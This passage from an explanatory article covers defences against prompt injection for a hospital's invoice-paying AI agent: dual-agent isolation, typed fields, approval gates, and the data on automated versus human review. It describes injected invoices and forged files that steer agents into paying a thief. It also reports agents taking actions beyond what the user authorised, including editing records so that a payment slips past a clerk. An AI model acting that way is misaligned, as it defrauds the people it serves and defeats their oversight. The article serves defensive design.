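| Set-up | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
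| One agent that writes a structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with an ordinary summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with a structured summary | 0 | 0% |

**Most of the protection came from separating the agents.** The structured summary helped a single agent considerably, but 49 of the 173 attacks that tried to steal budget figures still succeeded. None of those worked against two agents. Adding the structured summary to the two-agent design stopped the two attacks that had still succeeded, but a difference of two in 649 could easily be chance.

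The comparison probably makes every defence look more effective than it is. The single agent's rate is 100% because the researchers kept only the attacks that had beaten it. Models vary from run to run, so some of those attacks might have failed if repeated against the same agent. Nobody designed the attacks to still work after being summarised. The researchers also didn't report how well the two agents did their ordinary work.

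The actor wasn't fully isolated from the attackers' text. A simple filter found signs of an injection in 63.7% of the structured summaries, and the researchers let them all through to measure the leak. So the actor often read some of what the attacker wanted it to read, but ignored it. This breaks Willison's rule that free text from the quarantined model should never reach the privileged one. The reader can't send email even if an attacker fools it, but the actor's safety still depends partly on its ability to ignore injected instructions.

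### The invoice as typed fields

An invoice can do without a free-text summary. The hospital could have the reader return only typed fields, which have to follow a fixed format:

1. The reader, a model with no tools, receives the email and returns the supplier, the amount and the account number.
2. Software checks the format. The supplier must be one of those in the supplier file, the amount must be a number and the account number must have the right number of digits.
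3. Software compares the account number with the one in the supplier file. If they differ, it holds the invoice for the finance team.
4. If they match, it pays the account in the file.

The thief's £4,180 invoice fails at step 3. The thief could convince the reader that the manufacturer has changed banks, but the reader cannot pass that claim to the payment software.

A type restricts what a value looks like, and the value can still be false. The thief could send a second invoice with the manufacturer's real account number and an amount of £41,800, and it would pass every check above. A stranger gains little by sending the hospital's money to the manufacturer, but a dishonest supplier could use the same trick to overcharge. The hospital needs further checks on whatever the sender still controls:

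| Field | What the sender can still do | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Name any real supplier | Require an open purchase order with that supplier |
| Amount | Inflate the bill | Compare it with the purchase order and the delivery record |
| Invoice number, if included | Send a bill that the hospital has already paid, with a new number | Track how much of the purchase order remains unpaid |
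| Note, if included | Write instructions to whoever reads it | Leave it out, or show it only to a clerk, as plain text |

The note is the most dangerous addition because it can carry a prompt injection to any model that reads it later. It could also mislead a clerk with a false claim, such as that the finance director has already approved a higher price. The amount should therefore come from the purchase order, whatever the note contains.

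In this design, the part that makes payments doesn't need a language model. The model only reads the invoices, because ordinary software is bad at handling hundreds of layouts, and ordinary software does the rest. This is somewhat less convenient for the hospital, because a person has to deal with new suppliers, changed bank details and any question in the covering email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

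Labels and typed fields take engineering work, and a small company may want a rule it can apply in an afternoon. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

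If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta because the rule's second and third properties include the bank portal and payments. The hospital could comply by giving the reader access only to the emails and having separate software use the bank login.

The rule is a good way to spot a dangerous agent, but it is too coarse to show whether a redesign is safe. For example, it is unclear whether a payment agent that receives an amount from the reader is processing untrustworthy input. An amount with a free-text note attached would count, but a checked number is much less dangerous. Meta also treats an email agent as compliant if it can write only to trusted recipients, so a property can be partly present. Because the rule applies to one session at a time, it could miss malicious text that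 an agent saves in its memory and reads again in a later session.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also concedes that the rule fits some agents badly, such as those that run in the background, like the hospital's morning agent, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive.

### Can a useful agent ignore what it reads?

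Much of the email that people want agents to handle contains requests. An agent that could never act on an email would therefore be safe but not very useful.

These designs do let an agent use what it reads, within limits. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves open:

- **Fully specified:** "Pay £4,180 to the implant manufacturer."
- **Details left open:** "Pay the invoice in the latest email."
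- **Action left open:** "Do what this email asks."

All the designs can support the first kind of request, and the second if the hospital checks the details against its own records. Some can also handle a choice between a few known actions, such as whether to treat an email as an invoice, a reminder or a complaint.

Attacks succeed most often with the third kind, and labels can't make it safe. Garby and colleagues show why with their agent, Randori, which can declare in its plan that it will trust a particular file. This exception helped it complete 65% to 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs under attack. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the team removed the exception, both the attack and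 the genuine task failed, because a genuine file and a forged one come from the same place and so get the same label.

That success rate also understates how common the problem is. In about two thirds of the test cases, the user's task didn't need the tool the attacker wanted, so the attack would almost always fail even without labels. Two of the 423 harder runs succeeded, still only about 0.5%.

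How much usefulness a company gives up depends on the work. Costa and colleagues found that in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5.0% of its office tasks, the right sequence of steps depended on what the agent read. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, including on tasks where the steps depend on what the agent reads, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

Three kinds of work remain out of reach:

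- **Following an outsider's instructions.** An agent can't safely carry out whatever tasks a supplier's email lists, unless the company has approved each possible task in advance.
- **Open-ended investigation.** A coding agent has to read unfamiliar error messages and choose its next command accordingly, and nobody can list all the useful commands beforehand.
- **Judging whether a claim is true.** A label shows where a claim came from, so it can't stop a false product description from misleading a shopping agent, or a malicious email from distorting a summary.

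For open-ended work, it may be better to let the model read everything and restrict what it can do. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a compiler check each program the model writes before any of it runs. With an optional setting that tracks permissions, the compiler rejects programs that would use tools or data the task doesn't allow. In a test of usefulness, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service and similar tasks, about as many as a standard agent. An attacker could still make such an agent misuse the permissions it has, so a company would have to keep them narrow.

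Most of the hospital's invoices are of the second kind, with details left open, so typed fields suit them well. Hard cases, such as a supplier that really has changed banks, would go to a clerk.

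## When human approval is a real safeguard

Sending the hard cases to a clerk protects the hospital only if the clerk catches the bad ones. An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person accepts or rejects it, and if nobody responds, the action does not go ahead.

Other kinds of human oversight give weaker or different protection. Suppose the agent tries to pay the thief's £4,180 invoice:

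- With an **approval gate**, the payment waits until a clerk decides.
- With **monitoring**, the payment goes ahead while someone watches the agent and can stop it. That person may prevent a second bad payment but miss the first.
- With **after-the-fact review**, a clerk finds the payment in the log the next morning, when the money may be gone.
- **Dual control** is an approval gate that needs two people. It guards against one careless or dishonest clerk, but adds little if both look at the same misleading screen.

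### What the reviewer needs

To stop an injected action, the reviewer has to see what the agent will really do and have information that the attacker didn't supply. The reviewer also needs the time and authority to refuse before the action takes effect.

The approval screen should show what the agent will actually do. Suppose a clerk sees only the agent's own summary, "Pay £4,180 to the implant manufacturer, a verified supplier", and not the tool call, which contains a thief's account number. To prevent this, ordinary software, rather than the agent, should build the screen from the tool call itself. Commands are harder to display, because "run the reconciliation script" is accurate even if the agent has just rewritten the script.

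Anthropic faced a similar problem with auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model doesn't see the agent's messages, since the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the checking model evaluates the program. A screen for human reviewers could also leave out the agent's messages and show the program it wants to run.

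An approver needs information that the attacker didn't supply. Even if the clerk sees the account number and finds the same number on the invoice, the match proves nothing because the thief wrote the invoice. The clerk needs to check the supplier file or, if the manufacturer has supposedly changed banks, call a number the hospital already has. The camera buyer in the AP2 demonstration had the same problem because the approval screen repeated the merchant's excuse for the higher limit.

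**Time and authority.** The thief writes that the manufacturer will withhold implants for tomorrow's operations unless the hospital pays by noon. A junior clerk has 60 other payments to approve by then. Approving takes one click, but refusing requires the finance director's agreement. Most people would probably approve the payment. Refusing should be as easy as approving, and managers shouldn't blame a clerk when a sensible check delays a payment.

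**Approval is a safeguard only if it comes before the action takes effect.** Suppose the harness submits the payment at 9:00 and puts it in the clerk's queue at the same moment. If the clerk rejects it at 9:20, the thief already has the money, because the hospital's process only reviews payments after they are made. A less obvious version of this mistake is to require approval for payments but let the agent edit the supplier file freely. The agent can first change the manufacturer's account number in the file, so that the payment matches the file when the clerk compares them.

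The approval should also apply only to the exact action the clerk saw. If the agent can change the account number afterwards, the bank may receive a payment the clerk did not approve. The harness can prevent this by storing the call when it requests approval and submitting that stored copy.

### What the OCC and the FSB expect

The OCC, the US bank supervisor, distinguishes between oversight before an action and active monitoring. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, and large volumes of approvals may weaken oversight. The OCC also warns that a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't provide real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which draws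 on an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr.

The FSB's June draft also asked for more than formal approval, calling oversight meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive matters because a clerk whose manager counts only processed invoices has a reason not to look closely. The draft suggested rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends.

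For agents that make payments, the draft suggested controls including human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and having a person execute the payment. The final version in October went further, with CNA reporting that it says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and that more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses.

For the hospital, a change of account number, whatever the amount, is a better trigger for human approval than payment value alone. A £5,000 threshold would be easy to write, but it would let the thief's £4,180 invoice through without review and require a clerk to approve every large payment to suppliers the hospital has used for years.

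### How often people click "approve"

Most of the available data on human approval comes from coding agents, because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

These percentages are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user would approve all of those. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more telling. They may have rejected many for reasons of taste rather than safety, but they were evidently reading them.

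A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

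The testers could see the true command and were free to refuse it, and nothing had run yet. The four conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient, since a reviewer can have everything needed to refuse and still not pay attention. However, the testers were in a test environment and had nothing to lose. An accounts clerk who knows the suppliers might do much better, but nobody in this study checked payments.

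Users also turn off permission checks that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The hospital's administrators should therefore control these settings.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts without requiring people to be more careful. Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the announcement, reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84% in use inside the company. At that rate, 50 prompts would become eight. The figure counts only interruptions, so it doesn't show whether users caught more of the dangerous commands that remained. Other companies may also see a smaller reduction if their staff do work that needs more access outside the sandbox.

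### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose the hospital group's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day across all departments, and its rules send 1% of them for review, about the interruption rate in the LivePI test:

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 reviews

200 × 2 minutes = 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes.

That is nearly a full working day for one person, and most of the reviews would come after the point where Anthropic's testers were blocking only 5% of dangerous commands. If one of the 200 calls was an attack and the clerk did no better than those testers, the attack would probably succeed.

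Two minutes is also too short for the checks that matter most. A clerk might need ten minutes to phone a supplier about its new bank details. At ten minutes each, 200 reviews would take more than 33 staff hours a day, or the full-time work of at least four people. The hospital could hire them, but they would spend most of their time checking harmless actions, so it is better to send far fewer actions for review.

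### Which actions to gate and which to block

Requiring human approval is worthwhile when an action is fairly rare and sometimes legitimate, and a person can find out something that software can't. A request to pay a new supplier meets these conditions. Approval isn't a useful safeguard for reading the bank password, because the agent never has a good reason to do that, and asking a clerk only creates a chance that the clerk will say yes.

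| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a verified account for goods the hospital ordered and received | Allow, up to a limit the bank enforces | Software can compare the records |
| Pay a new payee or change a supplier's bank details | Gate, with a phone call | The supplier can confirm or deny it |
| Email a new recipient | Gate, showing the address and full text | A clerk can find out who the recipient is |
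| Delete billing records or make another irreversible change | Gate, with two people for the most serious | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Read stored passwords, turn off logging or create a forwarding rule | Block | The agent never needs to |
| Run commands | Confine to a sandbox with an egress allowlist | There are too many to review, and their effects are hard to see |

Suppose this leaves 12 actions a day that need approval. Reviewing them for ten minutes each takes two hours, less than a third of the time that 200 hurried reviews would need. The clerk can also phone every supplier whose details have changed.

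InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argues against relying only on permission prompts. In auto mode, the checking model is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

If the agent is blocked from creating forwarding rules, a clerk has to create one when the department needs it. For an action that comes up twice a year, that is less trouble than an approval gate.

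### Are automated checks better than people?

Some developers would go further and replace most human approval with automated checks. The experiment with 1,053 testers is their best evidence. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a tester review the commands that auto mode missed would have raised the total from 937 to 943, which hardly justifies paying a reviewer.

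Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task. It also covers only flagged sessions, and another model graded the harm.

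A third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, directly measured coding agents' resistance to prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checks. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated checks help, since Codex's automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Neither result shows how a human reviewer would have done.

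Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work for hours without interruption, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. Still, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. For a stream of routine commands, an automated check is probably better than a person who has already clicked "approve" 50 times that day.

The case for replacing human approval with an automated check is much weaker when a careful reviewer has few actions to approve. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed about nine of 52 real actions (17%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. It usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode, which relies on this check, is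 arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic hides tool results from the checking model to protect it from injected text, so this kind of check also cannot trace where a value in a tool call came from. At the hospital, the model would receive the request to process new invoices and the proposed £4,180 payment for the false invoice, but not the email that supplied the account number. It might well allow the payment, which a comparison with the supplier file would stop.

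The hospital can use the automated check for routine actions and human review for the few that need outside information. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode sensibly hands control to the user, or stops the agent if no user is present. The hospital's agent runs unattended, so it should stop at those limits.

The hospital can also measure its clerks the way the vendor measured the testers. Once a week, software could put a fake invoice in the approval queue and record whether the clerk rejects it, blocking the payment if the clerk approves it. This would be more informative than looking for clerks who approve everything, since a clerk who has seen only genuine invoices should approve them all. If clerks approve most of the fake invoices, the hospital should shorten the queue or stop using the agent for those payments.
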